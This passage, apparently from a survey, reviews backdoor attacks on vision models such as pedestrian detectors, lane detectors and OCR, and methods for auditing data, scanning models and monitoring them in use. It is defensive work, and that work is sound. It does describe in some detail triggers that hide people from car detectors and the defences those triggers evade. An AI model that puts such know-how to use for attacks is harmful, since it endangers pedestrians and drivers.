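The best evidence on this question concerns road signs and vehicles. *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested several types of detector on videos from cars and drones, with real trigger objects in the scenes. It found that the usual method of editing a trigger into stored training images works on classifiers but does not produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world.

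That finding counts against Chan and colleagues' claim that their attacks also work physically. They report experiments only with edited images. The finding also fits Qian and colleagues' results, in which the earlier type of backdoor hid people in only 3% to 22% of frames in real videos. Dunnett and colleagues cite the same weakness of synthetic triggers as a reason for looking beyond BadDet. Their own method, BadDet+, requires control of training.

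It doesn't contradict the T-shirt results, because Ma and colleagues trained their detectors on photographs of the actual shirt. An attacker who can photograph the trigger avoids the problem. This is more work, but almost anyone could take a few hundred photographs of a cheap shirt.

Doan and colleagues do not conclude that the threat is exaggerated. They designed their own method, MORPHING, specifically for object detection, and report that it plants backdoors that real objects activate, even when the poisoned images are correctly annotated. Their published videos show a trigger that makes detectors misclassify "Give way" and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs, and cars as motorcycles, but none of these examples involves a person going undetected. Their work shows that an attack's failure in one physical test is weak evidence of safety, but it can't establish how often a shirt would hide a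 pedestrian.

*Just Rotate it* (2022), which uses an object's angle as the trigger, illustrates the difference between classifiers and detectors. A traffic-sign classifier trained on digitally rotated pictures usually responded to real signs turned to the same angle, although success fell by about 15% to 40% when the rotation was only 15 degrees. The physical demonstration for detectors uses a rotated bottle, which is very different from a pedestrian.

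### Invisible, thermal and interactive triggers

An attacker who can edit the camera's images doesn't need a visible trigger. *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (Shin, 2024) describes training a second network to make tiny pixel changes inside a person's bounding box. These changes hid people from Faster R-CNN 98.3% of the time and from YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 more than 99% of the time. Shin assumes that the attacker controls the whole training process, and tested the attack only digitally. A person couldn't wear this trigger, and the same is true of the hidden codes used in person re-identification.

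Shin also found that when two people overlap in a picture, as in crowds, one person's trigger falls partly inside the other's box. Deleting only one of the boxes gives the model contradictory labels for the same pixels, so Shin hid everyone whose box overlapped. *TransCAB* reports a related effect from hiding the shirt's wearer in unrelated pictures, so that the boxes no longer matched the scene. The shirt then made other people disappear as well, and often bicycles. A badly planted backdoor can therefore hide more people than the attacker intended, which makes it more dangerous but also easier to notice.

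*Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) presents an attack meant to hide objects of any class that carry the trigger, and includes a physical test. According to Dunnett and colleagues, the attacker shrinks the annotated boxes of some objects to zero width and height instead of deleting them. An automatic check for zero-size boxes would find these immediately.

Detectors that use thermal images can also contain backdoors. *Physical Backdoor* (Yin et al., 2024) uses temperature as part of the trigger and reports highest success rates of 98.2% on standard thermal datasets and 98.4% at a traffic intersection and in a car park. A carmaker who adds a thermal camera to find pedestrians at night should therefore check the origin of its training data separately.

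Work since 2025 has concentrated on triggers that are more like everyday objects. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) provides about 11,800 annotated images with T-shirts and hats as triggers, which should make the clothing experiments easier to repeat. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug seen from many angles as the trigger for a backdoor intended to work with the mug at any position or size in the image.

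*Phantom*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, uses an interaction between objects as the trigger and attacks non-maximum suppression. This step keeps the box with the highest confidence among overlapping boxes, so a backdoor that gives a misplaced box a very high score could remove the correct one. *CIS-BA* (2025) also relies on interactions between objects. A reviewer looking for one suspicious object would have trouble finding such a trigger, because each object may look normal alone.

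### From general detectors to pedestrian datasets

Chan, Ma, Qian, Shin and the *TransCAB* researchers trained their detectors on VOC or COCO, which contain photographs of all kinds of scene, usually framed around a chosen subject. Caltech, CityPersons and KITTI contain images taken from moving cars, where many pedestrians are small, distant or partly hidden behind parked vehicles. Results on VOC and COCO are therefore direct evidence about a security camera that runs a general detector, but only indirect evidence about a dedicated pedestrian detector in a car.

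Some of the differences should make an attack harder. If a detector's only class is "pedestrian", the attacker can't make it mistake one class for another, and can only make it detect people who aren't there or miss people who are. Pedestrians who appear small in the image carry small triggers, and Chan and colleagues found that larger triggers worked better for hiding people. Crowded pavements also produce the overlapping boxes that caused trouble for Shin.

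Other differences could help the attacker. Pedestrians who are small or half hidden already have low confidence scores, so a backdoor has to lower those scores less to make the detector miss them. A reviewer is also more likely to excuse a missing box in a crowded street than in a VOC photograph of two people in a garden.

Distance is the hardest difference to judge. Ma and colleagues tested their shirt at up to 10 metres, but a car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and then brakes hard needs about 21 metres to stop. It should therefore already be braking when it is 10 metres from a pedestrian. If the backdoor worked only within that range, it would endanger someone behind a reversing car more than someone crossing a main road.

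But the range depends on the camera and the detector's resolution. The YOLO detectors in the tests shrank each frame to 416 pixels, so a 30 cm logo 10 metres away would be about 10 pixels wide. A car camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels would show the same logo at that size from 30 metres, if the detector did not shrink the image. A sharper camera, which normally makes a pedestrian detector safer, could therefore let the trigger work from far enough away to prevent the car from braking in time.

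An assessor can test whether a suspected trigger hides pedestrians by using the product's own camera to film the same person walking the same route with and without the trigger, at distances up to and beyond the car's stopping distance. The assessor should run the footage through both the suspect detector and a clean one, because even a clean detector sometimes misses people at 30 metres.

### When the system has more than one frame or sensor

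All of these success rates describe single images or video frames, but a car reacts to detections combined over several frames. Its *tracker* links boxes from successive frames, ignores detections that appear only briefly, and keeps a person's estimated position for a short time after the box disappears.

A backdoor with a 95% success rate can hide a person from a tracker for far longer than one with a 60% success rate. Suppose the tracker needs three detections in a row before it accepts that a person is there, the camera records 30 frames per second, and the backdoor fails on random frames. If the backdoor hides the person in 60% of frames, the tracker will have its three detections after 24 frames on average, or 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 11 metres. If the backdoor hides the person in 95% of frames, the average wait is about 8,400 frames, or more than four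 and a half minutes.

Real failures come in runs of consecutive frames, because a person who turns or walks into shadow usually stays there for a while. Even at an average of 60%, a tracker could therefore fail for several seconds, or it could detect the person immediately because the shirt was facing the other way. A study of a vanishing attack would be much more useful if it reported the longest run of missed frames as well as the average.

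The tracker helps most when the car has already detected the pedestrian before the trigger takes effect. If the trigger becomes readable only at 10 metres, a car at 50 km/h will cover the remaining distance in 0.7 seconds. A tracker that keeps a lost person's track for one second would let the car account for the pedestrian throughout. If the trigger works from the moment the pedestrian comes into view, the tracker has no earlier detection to keep.

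Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, do not register a picture printed on a shirt, so a separate detector that uses only their data should still find the wearer. Whether the car brakes then depends on how it combines that detector's results with the camera detector's. If either detector can trigger emergency braking, the backdoor in the camera's detector may do no harm. If both must agree, which prevents false alarms, the camera detector's miss could keep the car from braking. When the backdoor instead makes the camera's detector report a pedestrian who isn't there, the car would brake if either detector can trigger braking, but not if both must agree.

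A car may also use one model that takes in camera images and lidar data together. Developers often train such models with a single set of boxes for both sensors, so if someone deletes a person's box, that person counts as background in the lidar data too. The model could still learn to ignore the shirt and detect the wearer from the laser measurements, but no annotation trains it to do so. An assessor should check whether the second sensor has its own annotations and detector before treating it as a safeguard.

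## Checking training data and models for a backdoor

An assessor who has both the training data and the model should start with the data, because a single poisoned sample can reveal the trigger, which the assessor can then test on the model. An owner who downloaded a finished model usually has no training data and has to start with the model.

No single check is enough in either case. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), from IARPA's research programme on backdoors, recommends combining careful data sourcing, provenance checks on models, input filtering and continuous monitoring.

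The researchers who designed the attacks also ran most of the published tests of defences for these four tasks. A failed defence makes their attack look more serious, and they often tested defences built for image classifiers with little adaptation. Their results show that a particular defence failed in a particular set-up, which is much weaker than showing that nobody could detect the attack.

### Provenance

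The list of outsiders who could have altered the data or the model shows which parts need the closest inspection, but it can't reveal a poisoned sample.

The assessor can check a public dataset by comparing its files' *hashes*, short fingerprints that change when a file changes, with those the publisher lists. This detects an altered copy but not a dataset that the publisher poisoned. If an annotation service returns the images, comparing them with the originals reveals altered pixels, although these may only result from saving the files in another format. This comparison can't reveal a false annotation on an unaltered image.

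Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all its outside datasets and pretrained models, so TrojAI concentrated on finished models and excluded the search for poisoned training data. That approach suits someone who downloads a text-recognition model. But a carmaker that buys annotated road images has the training data and should inspect it before trying anything more complicated.

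### Auditing the annotations

In an annotation audit, a reviewer opens a random sample of training images and checks whether the annotations are right. The sample has to be large enough to include some poisoned images. If K of the N images in a dataset are poisoned and the reviewer opens n of them, each poisoned image stays out of the sample with a probability of 1 − n/N. The chance of including at least one is therefore about:

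1 − (1 − n/N)^K

In their smallest lane-detection attack, Han and colleagues poisoned 20 of TuSimple's 3,626 training images. A random check of 100 images would have about a 43% chance of including at least one poisoned image, and a check of 500 would have about a 95% chance. If 10% of the images were poisoned, as in the main experiments on BadLANE and DBALD, a random check of 100 would miss them all less than once in 40,000 attempts.

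Larger datasets are harder to audit if the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned images rather than a fixed share. If 20 of 100,000 images are poisoned, a check of 500 has only about a 10% chance of including at least one. Sampling each supplier separately helps a lot. If all 20 came from a supplier who contributed 400 images, a check of 100 of that supplier's images would have a 99.7% chance of including at least one, however large the rest of the dataset was.

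#### Including a poisoned image and recognising it

These probabilities describe only what is in the sample, and the reviewer also has to notice that something is wrong. The table gives the chance of catching at least one of the 20 poisoned TuSimple images, depending on how likely the reviewer is to recognise each one.

| Chance of recognising a poisoned image | 100 images checked | 500 images checked | All 3,626 checked |
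|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43% | 95% | 100% |
| 50% | 24% | 76% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 5% | 24% | 88% |
| 1% | Under 1% | 3% | 18% |

How likely a reviewer is to notice poisoned data depends on the task and on how the data is displayed. A lane annotation that is 60 pixels off is obvious when drawn over the photograph but invisible in a list of coordinates. A lane annotation rotated by 4.5° is harder to spot because it starts on the painted line. For re-identification, the reviewer should see each person's pictures together, and for OCR, a program should search the text for invisible characters.

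Clean-annotation poisoning falls near the bottom row of the table because the annotation matches everything the reviewer can see in the image. Checking more images therefore helps little. An audit that finds nothing is good evidence against crude mis-annotated poisoning but almost no evidence against clean-annotation poisoning.

A reviewer who treats errors as isolated mistakes can miss a backdoor, even when the errors are obvious. A sample of 500 would contain about three of the 20 poisoned images, mixed with ordinary annotation errors. If the reviewer corrects each one and moves on, the other 17 poisoned images stay in the dataset. It is better to collect all the errors and look for something they share, such as an object on the road, an item of clothing or a supplier.

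A model can help choose which images to inspect. The assessor trains it on other data, because a model trained on the images under review may have learned their false annotations. The assessor then runs it on those images and sorts them by how far its output differs from the annotations. An offset attack moves every lane point well away from the true line, so its poisoned samples should appear near the top of the list. This method can't find poisoned images whose annotations are correct.

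### Inspecting images at training resolution

Some clean-annotation poisoning becomes visible once the software shrinks the image. This applies to Han and colleagues' second method for lane detectors and to *TransCAB*'s T-shirt attack on pedestrian detectors.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could find their poisoned samples by looking at the shrunken images. They consider this unlikely because developers normally build the resizing into the training software, and annotation services check the original files. But an assessor with access to the training software can save each image just before it enters the model, draw the scaled annotation on it, and check those images instead. The poisoned samples are then roughly as likely to be recognized as mis-annotated ones.

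A program can also run this check on the whole dataset. It shrinks each image once with the training software's scaling function and once with a function that averages all the pixels in each block. The two results should look nearly the same for an ordinary photograph but differ sharply for a poisoned one, because the hidden picture occupies only the pixels that the training software weights most heavily. When an image shrinks to a quarter of its width and height, one of these pixels may determine the colour of a whole block in the first result but contributes only one-sixteenth of the average in the second.

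Han and colleagues suggest a similar comparison, between the original image and the shrunken one, but leave it for future work. They did test *median filtering*, which replaces suspicious pixels with a typical value from their surroundings, but the restored image still contained the cones, and its distribution of brightness values gave no useful warning. However, they report this for a single example, and they were trying to restore the image, which is harder than detecting tampering.

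Changing the scaling function could prevent the attack as well as detect it. Han and colleagues expect a random choice among common functions to give limited protection, and they expect that more complex functions might stop the attack but lose some image detail. None of the 21 lane detectors they surveyed used the averaging function, although common image libraries include it. If a developer switched to it, the model should receive something close to the harmless picture, with its correct annotation.

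None of this helps with clean-annotation poisoning that doesn't depend on resizing. For example, the altered bird pictures that Turner and colleagues used against classifiers look correctly labelled at any size.

### Software that searches for altered images

Forensic software looks for traces of editing or artificial generation in an image. Liao and colleagues tested three such programs on poisoned lane images, because they found no backdoor detectors made for lane detection. The most successful program, UniDetection, flagged 59% of BadLANE's poisoned images on CULane and 36% on TuSimple. It flagged only 2.7% and 0.2% of the images from their own attack, DBALD.

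The program also missed nearly all the images with the plain white square that earlier attackers put in the corner, flagging 2.6% of them on CULane and 0.1% on TuSimple, though a person would notice the square at once. The program checks for signs of image generation, and a white square has none, so a clean result from such a program is weak evidence that an image contains no trigger.

False alarms would be a problem even when checking for BadLANE. Liao and colleagues report only that all three programs were more than 90% accurate on clean images, so the programs could wrongly flag up to 10% of them. If 20 of TuSimple's 3,626 images contained BadLANE's trigger, UniDetection would flag about seven of them, along with as many as 360 clean images. A reviewer could check those 367 images by hand in a few hours, but could do almost as well by checking a larger random sample.

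They also asked Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, to look for visual anomalies in a sample of 100 poisoned images. It flagged 6% of the images with cones and 3% of those with mud. The low rates are unsurprising because mud and cones are normal on a road. A poisoned sample is suspicious because its annotation doesn't match the road, but the test, as they describe it, covered only the image. Asking the model whether the annotated lane follows the painted line would be a more useful test.

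The re-identification results are similar. To test DT-IBA, the attack that hides a code in a pedestrian's picture, its designers trained an existing poisoned-image detector on clean pedestrian pictures. The detector correctly classified more than 99% of clean pictures but only 1.3% of poisoned ones on Market-1501 and 2.7% on DukeMTMC-reID. Although the attack's own designers ran this test, the gap is too large for small changes in the set-up to explain.

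### Testing the model with suspected triggers

If the audit finds a possible trigger, the assessor can add it to new images and see whether the output changes. As with any claimed success rate, this test requires a clean model for comparison and harmless lookalikes of the trigger. If the assessor has no candidate from the data, they can try triggers from published attacks: a pair of cones, mud, a printed shirt, a shoulder bag, or a small patch beside a letter.

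A negative result applies only to the triggers tested, so a test with one shirt doesn't rule out a different shirt as a trigger. An attacker can also choose an object that no assessor would think to try. If a trigger causes no failures in 100 independent trials, it probably causes failures less than 3% of the time, but the trials must vary the distance, angle and light.

A positive result shows that the model has a dangerous fault, but not that someone planted it. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop what they call "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. A pedestrian detector might miss people in a certain uniform because annotators often overlooked them. The owner has to fix the fault either way, but the assessor needs evidence from the training data to tell an attack from an accident.

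### Scanning a model when the trigger is unknown

A *model scanner* checks whether a model contains a backdoor when the trigger is unknown. The TrojAI programme tested two main approaches over several years. Research teams built the scanners, and separate teams, including staff from the US standards institute NIST, evaluated them on data that the builders had not seen. This makes the programme's general conclusions more independent than most results in the field.

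*Weight analysis* looks for unusual patterns in the model's weights without running any images. Reese and colleagues report that it is fast and works best on small models, when the assessor has a reference set of other models. Its performance drops considerably on large, complex models. Building a reference set for a lane detector would probably mean training many clean and backdoored copies, which few buyers could afford.

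*Trigger inversion* works backwards from the model to find an input pattern that activates the backdoor. It takes much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, particularly as the models grew larger. They also found that a scanner built for one kind of task often fails on another, and that moving to a new task took the teams a lot of work.

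#### Why Neural Cleanse needs classes

Neural Cleanse is a well-known form of trigger inversion for classifiers. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model put almost any image in that class. It then checks whether one class needs a much smaller patch than the others. Suppose nine of ten classes need a patch of about 100 pixels, but "bird" needs only 12. The model probably has a backdoor that makes it classify images as "bird", and the 12-pixel patch resembles the trigger.

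Neural Cleanse works through a list of possible wrong answers, which a lane detector does not have. An attack could shift the detected lanes by 10 pixels or 60, to either side, or make them disappear. Han and colleagues therefore considered Neural Cleanse inapplicable to their attack and did not test it. An assessor could in principle search for a patch that makes all lanes disappear, then for one that shifts them left, and so on, but would have to guess which effect the attacker wanted.

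This approach suits some of the other tasks better than others. An OCR model like Calamari chooses from a fixed alphabet at each position, so for each character, a scanner could search for a small patch that makes the model output it. In re-identification, the scanner could search for a patch that makes the model give pictures of different people almost the same feature vector. That might find a fixed trigger such as the purple bag, but it would be less likely to find DT-IBA's hidden codes, which change with the target and the picture.

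#### Scanners for object detectors

Object detectors do have classes, so researchers have adapted trigger inversion to them in methods such as ODSCAN and Django. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) notes that both need full access to the model's internals and to training data. Someone who uses a detector through an online service therefore can't use them, a limitation that *ODPure* (2026) also points out for ODSCAN.

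The most informative recent comparison is *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, in which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested rival scanners and their own, DistScan, on 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN models. The backdoors were *scene-level*, meaning that one trigger disrupts the detection of objects throughout the image. DistScan classified an average of 97% of the models correctly, compared with about 70% for the best existing method they could apply. Guessing would have scored 50% if half the models were clean.

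Wang and colleagues give plausible reasons for the poor results. ODSCAN keeps its search manageable by assuming that a trigger acts locally and changes one specific class into another, but a scene-level backdoor doesn't work that way. Another scanner, MIA, checks for disagreement between the two stages of a two-stage detector, so it can't examine YOLO models, and it works less well when an attack corrupts both stages together. These results are weak evidence of how well ODSCAN would find a shirt that hides its wearer, because ODSCAN's assumptions suit that kind of attack much better.

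DistScan doesn't search for a trigger. It runs the model on clean images and counts the classes of the candidate boxes before non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It then compares those proportions with the proportions of objects in the training data, using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If B and R are the two sets of proportions and M is their average, the divergence is:

JS(B, R) = ½ KL(B, M) + ½ KL(R, M)

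KL(B, M) is the sum, over all classes, of B × ln(B/M). Suppose the training data contains 60% people and 40% cars. A model whose candidate boxes are 62% people and 38% cars has a divergence of about 0.0008. If the candidates are 85% people and 15% cars, the divergence is roughly 200 times as large. DistScan reports a backdoor when the divergence exceeds a chosen threshold.

This idea can't work for a detector whose only class is "pedestrian". All its candidate boxes and training objects belong to that class, so the divergence is zero for every model, clean or backdoored. Even in a detector with many classes, a backdoor that affects only people wearing a particular shirt would probably change the class proportions on clean images much less than one that disrupts whole scenes. Wang and colleagues did not include such a backdoor in their main experiments.

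The 97% is also probably optimistic. For each scanner, Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the same models used in the evaluation. That treats the scanners equally, but a real assessor has no set of models already known to be clean or backdoored with which to choose a threshold. Of the backdoored models, they kept only those in which the attack had worked very well. DistScan also needs the class proportions of the training data, which a buyer may have to get from the supplier under suspicion.

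A scanner with 97% accuracy still produces many false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 downloaded models have a backdoor, and the scanner correctly classifies 97% of the clean models and 97% of the backdoored ones. It would correctly flag about 10 models and wrongly flag about 30. An alarm is therefore a reason to run more tests. A model that passes can still have a type of backdoor that the scanner wasn't built to find.

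### Repairing the model

If the poisoned data came from a known supplier, the most dependable repair is to remove all that supplier's data and retrain. Retraining needs to start from weights the owner trusts, because a pretrained model can bring the backdoor back. An owner who has only the finished model usually *fine-tunes* it on clean data or *prunes* it by removing some of its neurons.

#### Fine-tuning

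Researchers tested further training on clean data against two lane-detection backdoors, and it weakened both but removed neither. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a LaneATT model that contained the BadLANE backdoor. The offset attack's success rate fell by 3.45 percentage points after 25 epochs (full passes through the training data) and by 7.41 points after 50, to about 87%. A model without a backdoor probably scores about 53% on this test, so 50 epochs removed less than a fifth of the increase caused by the backdoor.

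Liao and colleagues ran the same test on DBALD. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning, the success rate fell from 74.19% to 63.68%. The improvement is larger than it looks because a clean model may score between 30% and 47% on their images, in which case fine-tuning removed between a quarter and two-fifths of the attack's effect. Each team tested only one model with one attack, so the results don't show that longer training or larger changes to the weights would also fail.

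In the pedestrian-detection experiments, backdoors that make the model miss people or detect people who aren't there largely survived fine-tuning on clean data. A clean dataset contains many people but none with the trigger, so fine-tuning does little to change the model's response to the trigger.

#### Pruning

Pruning relies on the idea that some neurons respond mainly to the trigger and are mostly inactive on ordinary images. The defender runs clean images through the model and removes the neurons with the lowest average activity, hoping to remove the backdoor with them. In *fine-pruning*, the defender then trains the model a little more to repair the damage from pruning.

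The table shows the results of pruning a layer of 512 neurons in LaneATT, from experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Liao and colleagues. All figures except the number of neurons are percentages.

| Attack | Neurons removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadLANE | 0 | 95.5 | 94.5 |
| BadLANE | 75 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| BadLANE | 100 | 79.3 | 83.9 |
| BadLANE | 125 | 30.1 | 62.4 |
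| BadLANE | 150 | 8.1 | 33.0 |
| DBALD | 0 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| DBALD | 400 | 21.2 | 15.9 |

Removing neurons damaged normal lane detection before it disabled the backdoor. With 125 neurons removed, the BadLANE model placed only 30% of lane points correctly on ordinary images, but the attack still scored 62% on triggered ones. The attack's score dropped well below the probable baseline only when the model could hardly find lanes at all. DBALD's 15.9% likewise reflects damage to lane detection rather than removal of the backdoor.

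Han and colleagues found the same pattern when they pruned a layer of 1,024 neurons in SCNN. In the mis-annotated version of the attack, removing 250 neurons lowered accuracy only from 94.4% to 92.5% on clean images and from 70.5% to 69.5% on images with the cones, so the backdoor was almost intact. Removing 400 lowered accuracy to 77.7% on clean images and 63.4% on images with the cones. This narrowed the gap, but mostly because the model had become worse on clean images.

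These lane experiments are a weaker test of fine-pruning than they seem. Zhang and colleagues and Liao and colleagues tested fine-tuning and pruning separately. Han and colleagues describe the full method, which combines the two, but their account of the experiment covers only the pruning. Training after each round of pruning might have restored clean accuracy and allowed them to remove more neurons.

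The DT-IBA paper tested pruning followed by fine-tuning on its re-identification models, pruning the chosen layers until only 5% of their neurons remained. The attack's success rate fell slightly, and accuracy on ordinary queries fell at a similar rate, so no level of pruning removed the backdoor while keeping the model useful.

Reese and colleagues reach the same general conclusion from a much broader programme. They describe completely removing a backdoor without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem, because defenders can reduce the threat but can't be sure that nothing remains. Repairs are also harder to check in practice than in the attack papers, where the researchers knew the trigger and could measure whether a repair had worked. An owner who repairs a model because a scanner flagged it, without knowing the trigger, can't measure the attack's success rate before or after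 the repair.

### Monitoring in use

The last chance to catch a backdoor is when the trigger appears in front of the working system. STRIP, a common method for classifiers, mixes the incoming image with several clean ones and checks how the predicted class changes. A normal picture of a truck mixed with other pictures should produce varied and uncertain predictions. If the prediction stays "bird" for every mixture, a trigger is probably controlling it.

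STRIP measures this with *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes and low when it puts most of it on one. If a model gives "bird" 97% and one other class 3%, the entropy is about 0.2 bits. If it spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, the entropy is 3.3 bits. The calculation needs a probability for each class, so Han and colleagues ruled STRIP out for lane detection. Mixing two road photographs would also create a picture with two sets of lanes and no obvious correct answer.

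BadDet adapted the idea to object detectors. A simple version, which averaged the entropy of all the boxes in an image, accepted at least 30% of poisoned images when set to reject 5% of clean ones. The paper then introduced Detector Cleanse, which mixes each box with 100 samples taken from clean objects. Unusually low entropy suggests a nonexistent or misclassified object, and unusually high entropy suggests a trigger meant to hide an object.

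Detector Cleanse was tested on 500 clean and 500 poisoned images with Faster R-CNN. For the attack that hides people, the reported accuracy is 88.6%, with 9.0% of poisoned images accepted and 2.4% of clean images rejected. These three figures add up to 100%, as do the figures for the other attacks, so the two error rates must be shares of all 1,000 images. Since half of the images were poisoned, the method actually missed about 18% of the poisoned images and rejected about 5% of the clean ones.

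A false-alarm rate of 5% may be acceptable at a security gate, where a guard can look again. In a car whose camera takes 30 pictures a second, it would mean about 90 false alarms a minute. The method also needs a lot of computing. If each mixture needs its own run of the detector, an image with ten boxes needs 1,000 extra runs. The method is more realistic for checking recorded images afterwards.

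Sources disagree on how much prior knowledge Detector Cleanse requires. Its designers state that the user needs only a few samples of clean objects. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* says that it assumes full knowledge of the attack, and describes backdoor defences for object detectors as still at an early stage. The paper also reports that some methods from image classification can run on detectors, but are less effective there.

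Another approach is to clean the input instead of rejecting it. *ODPure* argues that discarding a suspicious image leaves the rest of the system without data, and presents a method that tries to remove the trigger's effect and pass the image on. This matters for a car, which must monitor the road continuously while driving.

Cleaning has failed against at least one re-identification attack. The DT-IBA paper tested Februus, which finds the part of the picture that most influences the model and replaces it with generated content. The attack still succeeded 93.75% of the time, because its hidden code covers the whole picture and replacing one part leaves most of the code in place. A purple bag or a printed shirt would be easier for Februus to find and replace, but it might remove part of the person as well.

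Checking detected lanes against a map, or an account number read by OCR against its check digits, is more practical because these checks don't depend on the trigger. A second model is a useful check only if it was trained on separate data, since two models trained on the same poisoned data may make the same mistake.

Whenever two sources disagree, the system should save the original images, including the frames just before and after. An assessor can learn little from one unexplained failure, but if 15 of 20 failures show the same kind of object beside the road, that object is a suspected trigger. The assessor can then search the training data for it and test the model with it.
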